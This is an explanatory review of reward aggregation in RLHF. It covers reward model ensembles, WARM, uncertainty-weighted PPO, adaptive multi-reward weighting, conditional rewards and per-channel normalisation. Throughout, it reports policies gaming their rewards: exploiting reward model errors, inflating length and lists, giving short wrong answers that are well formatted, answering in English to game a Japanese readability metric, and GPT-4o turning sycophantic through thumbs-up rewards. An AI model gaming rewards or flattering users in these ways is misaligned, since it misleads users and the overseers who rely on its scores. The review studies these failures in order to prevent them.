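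Preference training doesn't determine the constant added to a reward model's scores, and that constant affects these rules too. Suppose the second and third reward models each add 4 to all their scores for this prompt. They still rate X one point above Y, but X now scores (3, 7, 7) and Y scores (6, 6, 6). The mean still puts Y ahead by 0.33, but the minimum and the variance penalty now put Y ahead as well. Those last two rules require the members' scores to have a common zero point.

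*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the list of scores with a predicted distribution of rewards and derives a single reward from it. One of its derivations assumes a pessimistic version of the distribution, with a KL cost for departing from the prediction. The general formula for such a worst case is

$$-\frac1\eta\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta R}\right].$$

This is close to the mean when $\eta$ is small and approaches the minimum as $\eta$ grows. For normally distributed rewards, it equals the mean minus $\eta/2$ times the variance. In the example, the choice switches from Y to X when $\eta$ passes about 0.21. The three rules therefore differ mainly in how much pessimism they apply.

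### The first results, with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy had 1.4 billion, and the reward models in their main experiments had only 44 million. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to 75% with flipped labels. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation in either case, but the mean did when labels were flipped.

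The decline in the gold score was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. Ensembles still helped when the reward models grew to 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy. Ensembles of four models did about as well as ensembles of five.

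During PPO training with flipped labels, the variance between members grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty of 0.1. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean exploits individual members' mistakes, and that the penalty removes much of the incentive to do so.

The results were encouraging for 2023, but the experimental design favoured ensembles. Random label flips add noise without favouring any type of answer, so they don't teach all five members the same bias. Human labelling errors can be more systematic. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) points out that tired or confused annotators may fall back on simple cues such as length, bullet points or politeness. Every reward model trained on their labels can then learn the same preference.

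### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and compared two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. The members of a *finetune ensemble* start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning, much as in the earlier experiments. The members of a *pretrain ensemble* each come from a separate pretraining run, with different starting weights and a different sample of text.

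Separate pretraining matters because a reward model gets most of its internal features from pretraining, and fine-tuning fits them to a much smaller set of preferences. Models with the same features are likely to extrapolate similarly. When one reward model picked its highest-scoring answer from several, others with the same pretraining also tended to overrate that answer, while those with different pretraining scored it much lower.

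Pretrain ensembles did better than finetune ensembles and single reward models. On the Reddit summarization task, summaries selected by the mean score of a pretrain ensemble beat those from the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. In PPO runs, a larger T5 evaluator's scores fell most often with single reward models, and fell with pretrain ensembles only when the members were the smallest reward models. But that evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on that data, detected more reward hacking, so the T5 evaluator probably shared some of the reward models' bias.

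Eisenstein and colleagues then identified five changes in the policies' answers that ensembles failed to prevent. In the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against a pretrain ensemble, roughly half were. Three of the five members produced a similar rise when used alone, and the average of the members' rewards also favoured lists. Using the lowest reward instead of the average might have limited this change better. It would have helped less with the Reddit summaries, because all the members rewarded the changes there. Those summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original posts. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, every member led the policy to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

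The researchers' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. The models disagree more on many unusual answers, but low disagreement does not mean that an answer is safe.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the algebra behind this limit. Suppose that the score from member $j$ is

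$$r_j=q+c+u_j,$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error that all members share, and $u_j$ is that member's own error. If these errors are independent and average zero, and all the $u_j$ have the same variance, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\text{Var}(c)+\frac{\text{Var}(u_j)}{k},$$

$$\text{expected disagreement}=\frac{k-1}{k}\,\text{Var}(u_j).$$

Adding members to the ensemble reduces only their individual errors. The shared error does not appear in their disagreement, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. Scores of (3, 3, 3) could mean that the true quality is 3 and every score is correct, or that it is 1 and every score is 2 too high. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence beyond the scores, such as an exact check of the answer.

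Correlation between errors also limits the value of a larger ensemble. If the members' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ members reduce variance as much as

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between nine language-model judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were worth about 1.5. This figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and their own algebra shows that random noise in such a reference looks exactly like an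 error shared by the whole ensemble.

When reward models mostly share the same errors, a better aggregation rule should make little difference, and the evidence mostly supports this. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between rules, with the mean usually at or near the top. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules on 120 test problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and an ensemble of five judges selected one. The mean selected a correct answer for 10% of problems, while the minimum and a penalty for disagreement each did so for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. At least one correct answer was available for about 37% of the problems, so all the rules missed most of the possible gain. Five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points on average, although the uncertainty interval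 ran from 0.3 to 5.8. The experiment used best-of-$n$ selection with a very weak policy, so it is weak evidence of how a large modern model would behave after thousands of training steps.

### Averaging the weights with WARM

An ordinary ensemble has to run every member on every rollout, so its cost grows in proportion to its size. WARM, short for Weight Averaged Reward Models, avoids this by merging the members into a single reward model. Ramé and colleagues fine-tune $M$ reward models with weights $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_M$ and then use

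$$\phi_{\text{WARM}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i.$$

WARM can average the weights of its reward models because they start from the same pretrained model and stay close enough together that weights between theirs also work well. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless network. WARM varies the learning rate, the order of the data and the exact checkpoint from which each reward model starts.

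Weight averaging can also suppress errors that appear in only a few members. In a simplified model with many members, Ramé and colleagues show that averaging the members' scores scales the contribution of a feature learned with probability $p$ by $p$, while averaging their weights scales it by $p^2$. A feature learned in 20% of training runs keeps 20% of its contribution under score averaging and 4% under weight averaging. A feature learned in every run keeps its full contribution under both. WARM should therefore help with accidental errors but not with a bias, such as a preference for length, that every member learns from the data.

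In the experiments, Google's PaLM models summarised Reddit posts, and a large PaLM model replaced human raters. The large model preferred the WARM-trained policy's summaries to those of a policy trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. It had also supplied the preference labels for the reward models, so the result measures how well the policy matched that model's preferences, which may differ from people's. Scores from a separate reward model during training showed that WARM delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Averaging ten members delayed it longer than averaging six, but didn't raise the best score.

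WARM also did better than averaging the scores, but that comparison used an ensemble of only two members because of the computing resources score averaging needs. A larger ensemble, or one with separate pretraining, might have done better. WARM needs members with related weights, so it can't use separate pretraining, the source of diversity that helped most in *Helping or Herding?*. The merged model also returns only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

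Other methods use less computation but still estimate uncertainty. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share one large network and give each member its own output layer or a small set of extra weights. In a comparison it cites, the extra weights worked better against reward hacking. Sharing most of a network probably makes shared errors more likely, for the same reason that shared pretraining does. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a single reward model that predicts a range of scores. It takes the median as the reward and uses the width of the range to stabilise GRPO. It calibrates the range on a fixed set of answers, and the guarantees from such calibration normally weaken as the policy drifts and produces answers unlike those in the set.

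### Moving less where the scores disagree

The variance penalty in an ensemble changes the reward itself. Banerjee and colleagues leave the reward alone and use the variance to decide how far the policy may move. For an answer $y$ with reward $r$ and variance $\sigma^2$, their version of PPO increases

$$r-\sigma^2\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the current and starting policies. Doubling an answer's probability costs 0.07 if the variance is 0.1, but 1.39 if the variance is 2. An uncertain answer costs nothing extra while its probability stays where it started. If its probability falls, the logarithm becomes negative and the policy gains from the change, so the rule also encourages the policy to write uncertain answers less often.

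Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2 against an ensemble of ten reward models and used a larger reward model to measure the true reward. They trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the new rule. The average true reward was 0.31 with ordinary PPO and 0.34 with the new rule, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the new rule reduced the variance of the results from 0.076 to 0.012 and the share of results worse than the starting policy from 29% to 5%.

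The same pattern appeared with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, but those runs did not use an ensemble. Instead, a language model gave a range of scores for each text. The researchers drew each training reward at random from that range and defined its midpoint as the true reward. This guaranteed that the variance estimate was correct and that no errors were shared or systematic. The supporting theory also assumes that errors average zero and are independent across answers.

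Part of the benefit may also come from a stronger penalty overall. As written, ordinary PPO's objective multiplies the logarithm by 1, while the new rule's multiplies it by the variance, which is 33 for a range 20 points wide. Comparing the new rule with ordinary PPO at the same average penalty would show how much the weighting itself contributes.

### When the scores measure different things

All these methods assume that every score estimates the same quality, the single $q$ in the equation from Afrin and Shihab. That assumption does not hold for reward channels with different goals.

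Suppose three reward models all give an answer 6 for helpfulness, and three others all give it 2 for brevity. If a program pools the six scores as though they came from one ensemble, their variance is 4, and a variance penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ reduces the mean score from 4 to 2. The policy loses half its reward to a penalty meant for uncertainty, even though the three scores for each quality are identical.

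Several judges of a single quality may be estimating different things. The score ranges in the Mistral and Qwen runs represented how much people differ over the aesthetic value of a text. If those people have different tastes, they can disagree widely without anyone being wrong, and penalising a wide range steers the policy towards uncontroversial writing. That may be desirable, but it involves choosing whose preferences count.

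When a run has several goals and several reward models for each, the program can apply an ensemble rule within each reward channel and then combine the channels with a separate rule. In the example, the two groups would give 6 for helpfulness and 2 for brevity, with no deduction for uncertainty, and the designers would still have to decide how much weight to give brevity relative to helpfulness.

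## How easy rewards crowd out hard ones

Training on several rewards can fail even when every score is accurate. Yuan, Fan and colleagues study this in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, mainly with three automatic checks on mathematics answers. The correctness score is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer. The format score is 1 if the response consists of a tagged block of reasoning followed by a tagged answer. The length score is 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,000, where generation stops.

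The policy can learn to add tags or stop early on any problem, but it earns the correctness reward only by solving the problem.

### Different answers, same total

The three scores for an answer form its *profile*. Three pass-or-fail rewards allow eight profiles, but their equal-weight sum has only four possible totals. A correct answer and a wrong one can therefore get the same total, as with rollouts A, B and C in the earlier four-rollout example. Yuan and colleagues call such ties *profile aliasing*.

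Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains these profiles:

| Number of rollouts | Correctness | Format | Length | Total | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.73 |

The update reinforces each correctly formatted wrong answer as strongly as each badly formatted correct one, and the group has twice as many of these wrong answers. Correct answers in the wrong format were common before training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 86.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, but used the required format in only 47.6% of its answers, so at least 38.8% of its answers were correct but badly formatted.

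Aliasing explains why training may fail to favour correct answers, but not why accuracy falls. An answer that passes all three checks scores 3, higher than anything in the table, so the policy could in principle learn the format and keep its accuracy.

### How correct answers become rare

The 3,000-token limit makes long reasoning risky. A response that reaches it has usually not closed its tags or given a final answer, so it can lose all three rewards.

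Suppose a long attempt finishes in time with probability $q$ and is then correct 60% of the time, while a short attempt always finishes but is correct only 10% of the time. If both use the tags, their expected totals are $2.6q$ and 2.1. The long attempt earns more only if it finishes in time at least 81% of the time, whereas 17% would be enough if correctness were the only reward. On hard problems, equal weights can favour a quick wrong answer even though all three scores are accurate.

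In one run by Yuan and colleagues, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090 between steps 35 and 40, while the combined format and length rewards rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. If length is counted as pass or fail, at least 79% of the answers at step 40 were short and well formatted but wrong.

As correct answers become rarer, more groups contain none. Every correctness score in those groups is 0, so only format and length affect the advantages. If all problems were equally hard, about 91% of groups of eight would contain a correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, but only 53% at 0.090. Real problems vary in difficulty, which concentrates the correct answers in even fewer groups.

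Yuan and colleagues call this *shortcut lock-in*. The policy can still learn from a correct answer. If one answer in a group of eight passes all three checks and the other seven are short and wrong, the correct one has an advantage of 2.65. But the policy rarely writes such an answer, and it learns nothing from a group in which every answer has the profile (0, 1, 1).

### Weights that change during training

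Yuan and colleagues propose Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which recalculates the weights during training. For each reward $i$, it tracks a running mean $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the mean, $\Delta_i$. With the settings for mathematics, it computes three factors:

$$S_i=\text{softplus}\big(5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big),\qquad V_i=1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i},\qquad P_i=\text{softplus}(-5\Delta_i).$$

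Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the running means, and $\text{softplus}(x)=\log(1+e^x)$ is a smooth, positive function that increases with $x$. The shortfall factor $S_i$ is large when a reward lags behind the others, the volatility factor $V_i$ is large when the reward's scores vary a lot relative to their mean, and the progress factor $P_i$ is large when the reward is flat or falling. AMRP multiplies the three factors and rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

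Suppose accuracy averages 0.10, format and length average 0.95, and none of them is changing. AMRP then gives accuracy a weight of 2.87 and the other two 0.07 each. A correct answer that fails the format and length checks scores 2.87, while a wrong answer that passes both scores 0.13. If accuracy later reaches 0.55 while format and length drop to 0.70, the weight on accuracy falls to 1.48.

*DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed two simpler rules. The inverse rule gives more weight to rewards with low averages, and the delta rule gives more weight to rewards that have recently improved. The results were mixed. On a set of online shopping tasks, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with equal weights lowered its average score from 48.27 to 45.88, while the inverse rule raised it to 51.58. With a smaller Llama model, training with either equal weights or the inverse rule lowered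 the average. On question answering with citations, both rules scored within about 1.5 points of equal weights on average.

Yuan and colleagues compared these rules with AMRP on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They averaged the results over MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems, AMC and the harder AIME.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
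| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
| DRBO, inverse rule | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| DRBO, delta rule | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

AMRP finished 23.2 points above fixed equal weights on accuracy but only 4.8 above the untrained model, so most of its advantage came from avoiding the accuracy loss seen with fixed equal weights.

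Three of the other methods beat fixed equal weights on accuracy, format and length, so the run with equal weights did not just trade accuracy for the other two. Its total was lower than that of other runs even under the equal weighting it was trained on, which supports the idea that the policy became stuck.

Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to each of the other rewards helped only partly. With weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, a correct answer that fails the other two checks scores 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that passes both. The inverse rule may have done poorly for a similar reason. It adds 1 to each average before inverting it, so averages of 0.10, 0.95 and 0.95 give weights of about 1.41, 0.80 and 0.80, ignoring a term that depends on how often the rule samples each reward. The delta rule's result is harder to explain, because the rule favours rewards that are already improving,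 which early in training should be format and length, yet it preserved more accuracy than the inverse rule.

### How far the mathematics results go

The results come from single training runs, and the AIME test has only 30 problems. Yuan and colleagues tested the models on each problem 32 times but used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the repeats add little information. AMRP's gain over the untrained model on AIME, from 26.04 to 31.98, equals about two problems.

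This noise makes it hard to judge the three factors separately. Removing the progress factor lowered average accuracy from 60.72 to 57.12, mostly because the AIME score fell nine points. But this factor barely affects the weights, because each new batch contributes only a tenth of the running mean. If the running mean for accuracy were 0.258 and the next batch scored 0.090, the progress factor would rise by only 6%. For pass-or-fail rewards, the volatility factor depends only on the pass rate, so it mostly measures shortfall a second time.

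Yuan and colleagues tested twelve settings of AMRP, and average accuracy ranged from 54.45 to 60.72. The default setting scored highest. Two others scored slightly below the untrained model, but all twelve did much better than fixed equal weights.

The token limit also affects the comparison with the untrained model. Liu and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens per answer and measured an AIME accuracy of 63.7% for a model with the same name, compared with 26.04% under a limit of 3,000. AMRP may therefore have taught the policy to finish within the limit more than it improved the policy's mathematics.

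The starting model and the algorithm also matter. Fixed equal weights raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base from 8.49% to 15.87%, while AMRP raised it to 18.60%. With PPO, Qwen3-4B-Instruct kept an accuracy of 54.34% under fixed equal weights, even though PPO used the same sum and the same profiles therefore tied. Its format and length scores also stayed near 55%, so PPO had probably not raised the easy rewards as far by the end of the run.

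The same imbalance appeared in question answering with citations. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, fixed equal weights raised the citation score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 38.99 to 44.62 but lowered correctness from 22.17 to 18.00. AMRP raised both, to 59.51 and 23.50. In one example from these experiments, the retrieved text contained the answer, Rob Davies. The model cited the right document and fluently described the Department of Trade and Industry, but never named him.

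When a reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence, AMRP raised the average score by less than a point compared with fixed equal weights. The three scores were highly correlated, so there was less imbalance to correct. The same reward model supplied the test scores, so this experiment could not reveal overoptimisation.

### A summary score that hides the failure

Fixed equal weights beat AMRP by 75.35 to 66.75 on the average of accuracy, format and length. This average is the sum that the fixed-weight run trained on, divided by three, so it repeats the weighting that caused accuracy to fall in training. Compared with the untrained model, the fixed-weight policy lost 18.4 points on accuracy but gained 68.8 on format and 37.8 on length, which raised its average by 29.4 points.

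Changing the weights in the summary changes the winner. AMRP comes out ahead if accuracy counts for more than 51% of the average, with format and length sharing the rest equally. The untrained model beats the fixed-weight policy only if accuracy counts for more than 74%. Researchers should choose the weights before seeing the results, based on what the model is for.

The share of answers that are both correct and well formatted would be a better summary for this task, because a well-formatted wrong answer would earn no credit. The published scores only put limits on this share. Across the three tests combined, it is at most 26% for the untrained model, between 32% and 38% for fixed equal weights, and at least 39% for AMRP. AMRP therefore beats fixed equal weights on this measure, whichever answers passed each check. Fixed equal weights also beat the untrained model, so someone who needs the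 format could reasonably prefer the fixed-weight policy to the untrained model despite its lower accuracy.

*Focal Reward* (2026) describes the same problem with rubrics, where a model can get a high total score while remaining very weak on some criteria. It proposes giving more weight to criteria further from their maximum score, and reports better results than the strongest fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons.

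### When the easy reward is hard to identify

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, provide separate evidence from two or three training runs per method. They trained a model with seven billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on correctness and length. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each reward's weight by

$$(1-s)^\gamma,$$

where $s$ is the reward's average as a share of its possible range and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If length is at 95% of its range and correctness at 50%, $\gamma=0.75$ makes correctness count 5.6 times as much as length, assuming their original weights were equal.

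Average accuracy fell from 47.8% before training to 33.2% (±0.7) with fixed-weight GRPO, while SA-MRPO reached 49.9% (±2.1). Their answers averaged similar lengths, 834 tokens for GRPO and 856 for SA-MRPO, so shorter answers alone cannot explain GRPO's lower accuracy.

SA-MRPO's small average gain over the untrained model is less certain than the comparison between trained methods. On AIME, SA-MRPO scored 28.3%, far below the untrained model's 50.0%, and its average was higher only because of gains on other tests. The 50.0% is also hard to reconcile with results from Liu and colleagues, who found that 85.6% of AIME answers from what appears to be the same untrained model ran past 4,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues stopped generation at 4,096. Different prompts may explain some of the discrepancy.

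Which reward is easy depends on the task. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a model to judge answers through simulated discussion, reports that format stops improving after about 50 steps while correctness keeps improving throughout training. In a tool-calling task in *SAW* (2026), correctness levels off quickly while format keeps changing. Lowering the weight on format in both cases would help the first task and probably hurt the second.

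An adaptive rule can respond to these differences even when no one knows in advance which reward is easy. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their method gave more weight to accuracy than to conciseness, which fits the idea that accuracy takes longer to learn.

But a reward's average can stay low even when the policy has nothing more to learn. If a faulty check rejects half of all good answers at random, its average can never approach the maximum, and both SA-MRPO and AMRP may keep giving that reward a large weight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to a reward's maximum may differ from how much the policy can improve, and their method was sensitive to corrupted length rewards. Adaptive weights therefore suit exact checks better than unreliable judges.

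### Rewarding short answers only when they are correct

Changing the reward itself can stop wrong answers from earning points for brevity. Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B with rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length in steps to 0.25. They then replaced the length reward with a *conditional reward*, which is 1 only if the answer is correct and within the limit.

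Before training, the model solved 55.4% of AIME problems, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded the length limit. The table gives the results after training with GRPO and with GDPO, which normalises the rewards separately before adding them up.

| Answers that earn the length reward | Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All short answers | 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
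| All short answers | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| All short answers | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| All short answers | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Correct short answers | 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Correct short answers | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by less than 1.5 percentage points and accuracy by less than 2. Every run that rewarded all short answers ended with lower accuracy than the untrained model.

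The GRPO formula explains part of this insensitivity. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and two of them are short. With a length weight of $w$, their totals are $w$, $w$, 0 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels $w$, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1 whether the weight is 1 or 0.25. On problems the policy always gets wrong, a smaller weight therefore does not reduce the pressure for short answers. This does not explain the GDPO results, because GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward.

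The conditional reward removes that pressure, because every wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length. It also prevents ties between correct and wrong answers. A correct short answer scores $1+w$, a correct long one scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so any positive $w$ favors correct answers over wrong ones and, among correct answers, short ones over long ones.

With the conditional reward at full weight, GDPO's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the untrained model's, and its share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Both policies still wrote far fewer overlong answers than the untrained model.

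GDPO's 57.7% is 2.3 points above the untrained model, less than one AIME problem is worth, and Liu and colleagues report a single figure for each setting. Across all five mathematics tests, GDPO with the conditional reward at full weight averaged 70.4%, against 68.8% for the ordinary length reward and 68.0% for the untrained model. The evidence that GDPO avoids losing accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves on the untrained model.

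The conditional reward can also fail to encourage short answers on hard problems, because no answer earns the length reward when every answer in a group is wrong. This may be why, with GDPO, 12.3% of answers were too long on AIME but only 1.4% on MATH, an easier test.

Designers must also decide which reward controls the other. The general version from Liu and colleagues gives one reward only when another reaches a chosen threshold, so errors in the controlling reward affect both. If the correctness check rejects a correct short answer, that answer loses the length reward as well. This risk is fairly small with an exact mathematics check but would be much larger with a reward model for helpfulness.

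### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

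The account is consistent with how a weighted sum works. If a run has two equally weighted rewards and gains a third with the same weight, each original reward's share of the total weight falls from a half to a third, even though its own weight is unchanged. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights or the scores during training, so outsiders cannot check how much this effect contributed.

The case also differs from the mathematics runs because the added reward was itself biased. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. A thumbs-up may record that a user liked an answer without showing that the answer was good for them. The update therefore probably added a biased reward and weakened the check on that bias.

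OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so they partly repeated the signal that training had just added. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

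## What normalisation does to a combined reward

A reward's stated weight does not fully determine its influence on training, because GRPO also rescales the scores within each group. Ordinary GRPO adds the reward channels before normalising, while per-channel normalisation normalises each channel first and then adds them.

Several research groups have proposed the reversed order under different names. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) uses it to keep one reward from dominating the others. GDPO (Liu and colleagues) also normalises a second time over the whole batch.

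### The reward with the widest spread

Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of reward $R_i$ within a group, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the total. Ichihara and colleagues prove that under GRPO the correlation between a reward and the advantage $A$ is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\text{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}.$$

The theorem follows from the definition of the advantage, which is the total reward minus a constant, divided by $\sigma$. The advantage's covariance with $R_i$ is therefore the covariance of $R_i$ with the total reward, divided by $\sigma$. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ as well turns this into a correlation. The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, but the formula also holds in a small one if the variances and covariances are computed from that group.

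For independent rewards the covariances are zero, and the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. Suppose two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their total has a variance of $1+25=26$ and a standard deviation of 5.10. The correlations with the advantage are therefore $1/5.10=0.196$ and $5/5.10=0.981$. The second reward accounts for 96% of the advantage's variance and the first for 4%, although both have a weight of 1.

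Per-channel normalisation changes the correlation to

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A)=\frac{1+Z_i}{\sqrt{K+Y}},$$

where $K$ is the number of rewards, $Z_i$ is the sum of reward $i$'s correlations with the others, and $Y$ is the sum of all the $Z_i$. For two independent rewards this gives $1/\sqrt2=0.707$ each. The original scales no longer matter, so scoring a reward from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 has no effect.

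Under GRPO, training can lower a reward that has a small spread, even if its weight is positive. If the two rewards in the example have a correlation of −0.5, the first reward's correlation with the advantage is −0.33, so training tends to lower that reward. This happens whenever the correlation between the rewards is below −0.2. When that correlation is −0.5, per-channel normalisation gives both rewards a correlation of 0.5 with the advantage.

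When there are three or more rewards, they can still have unequal influence after per-channel normalisation. A rubric that lists nearly the same criterion twice, for example, doubles that criterion's weight. If two criteria always agree and a third is independent of them, the first two each have a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, and the third has a correlation of 0.45.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does, doesn't stop the reward with the widest spread from dominating either. Dividing every advantage in a group by the same number has no effect on correlations, so removing that step doesn't change them.

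A reward's wide spread may also be mostly noise. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on a simple problem with 50 possible actions, each with a fixed value. Each of three rewards was that value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. The first reward was the least informative but dominated the sum, and GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the other two. MO-GRPO improved all three.

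### A model that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues also trained three open models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model, considering both accuracy and readability. The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were as follows.

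| Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised the readability score partly by training Llama to answer in English. In one example, the prompt asked for an easily readable Japanese translation of a sentence about technology and working from home. The GRPO-trained model wrote a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO-trained model wrote in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT. The English sentence presumably scored high on jReadability because it had no Japanese words for the metric to count as difficult.

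The English sentence scores 1.56 in total and the Japanese one 1.09. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight gets the English scores and the other seven get the Japanese scores. GRPO gives the English rollout an advantage of 2.65, so the policy becomes more likely to write English. With per-channel normalisation, the English rollout gets 2.65 for readability and −2.65 for accuracy, so its total advantage is zero.

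The two would also cancel if the rollout gained only 0.01 in readability and lost 0.5 in accuracy. Per-channel normalisation removes differences in scale by discarding the absolute size of every gain and loss, which loses useful information if those sizes are meaningful.

The other two models kept writing Japanese, and their results are harder to interpret. GRPO lowered the BLEURT score of Sarashina, a Japanese model, from 0.66 to 0.62, yet the judge still preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for MO-GRPO. With Qwen2.5-3B, MO-GRPO changed neither training score by more than 0.01, but the judge preferred the trained model 88.8% of the time. The judge must have favoured some quality that the average scores didn't capture.

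The same failure occurred in English-to-Chinese translation, where the readability reward, TRank, can score many languages. Before training, the Llama model wrote something other than Chinese for 14.7% of the test sentences. GRPO raised this to 68.7% and Dr. GRPO to 70.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%.

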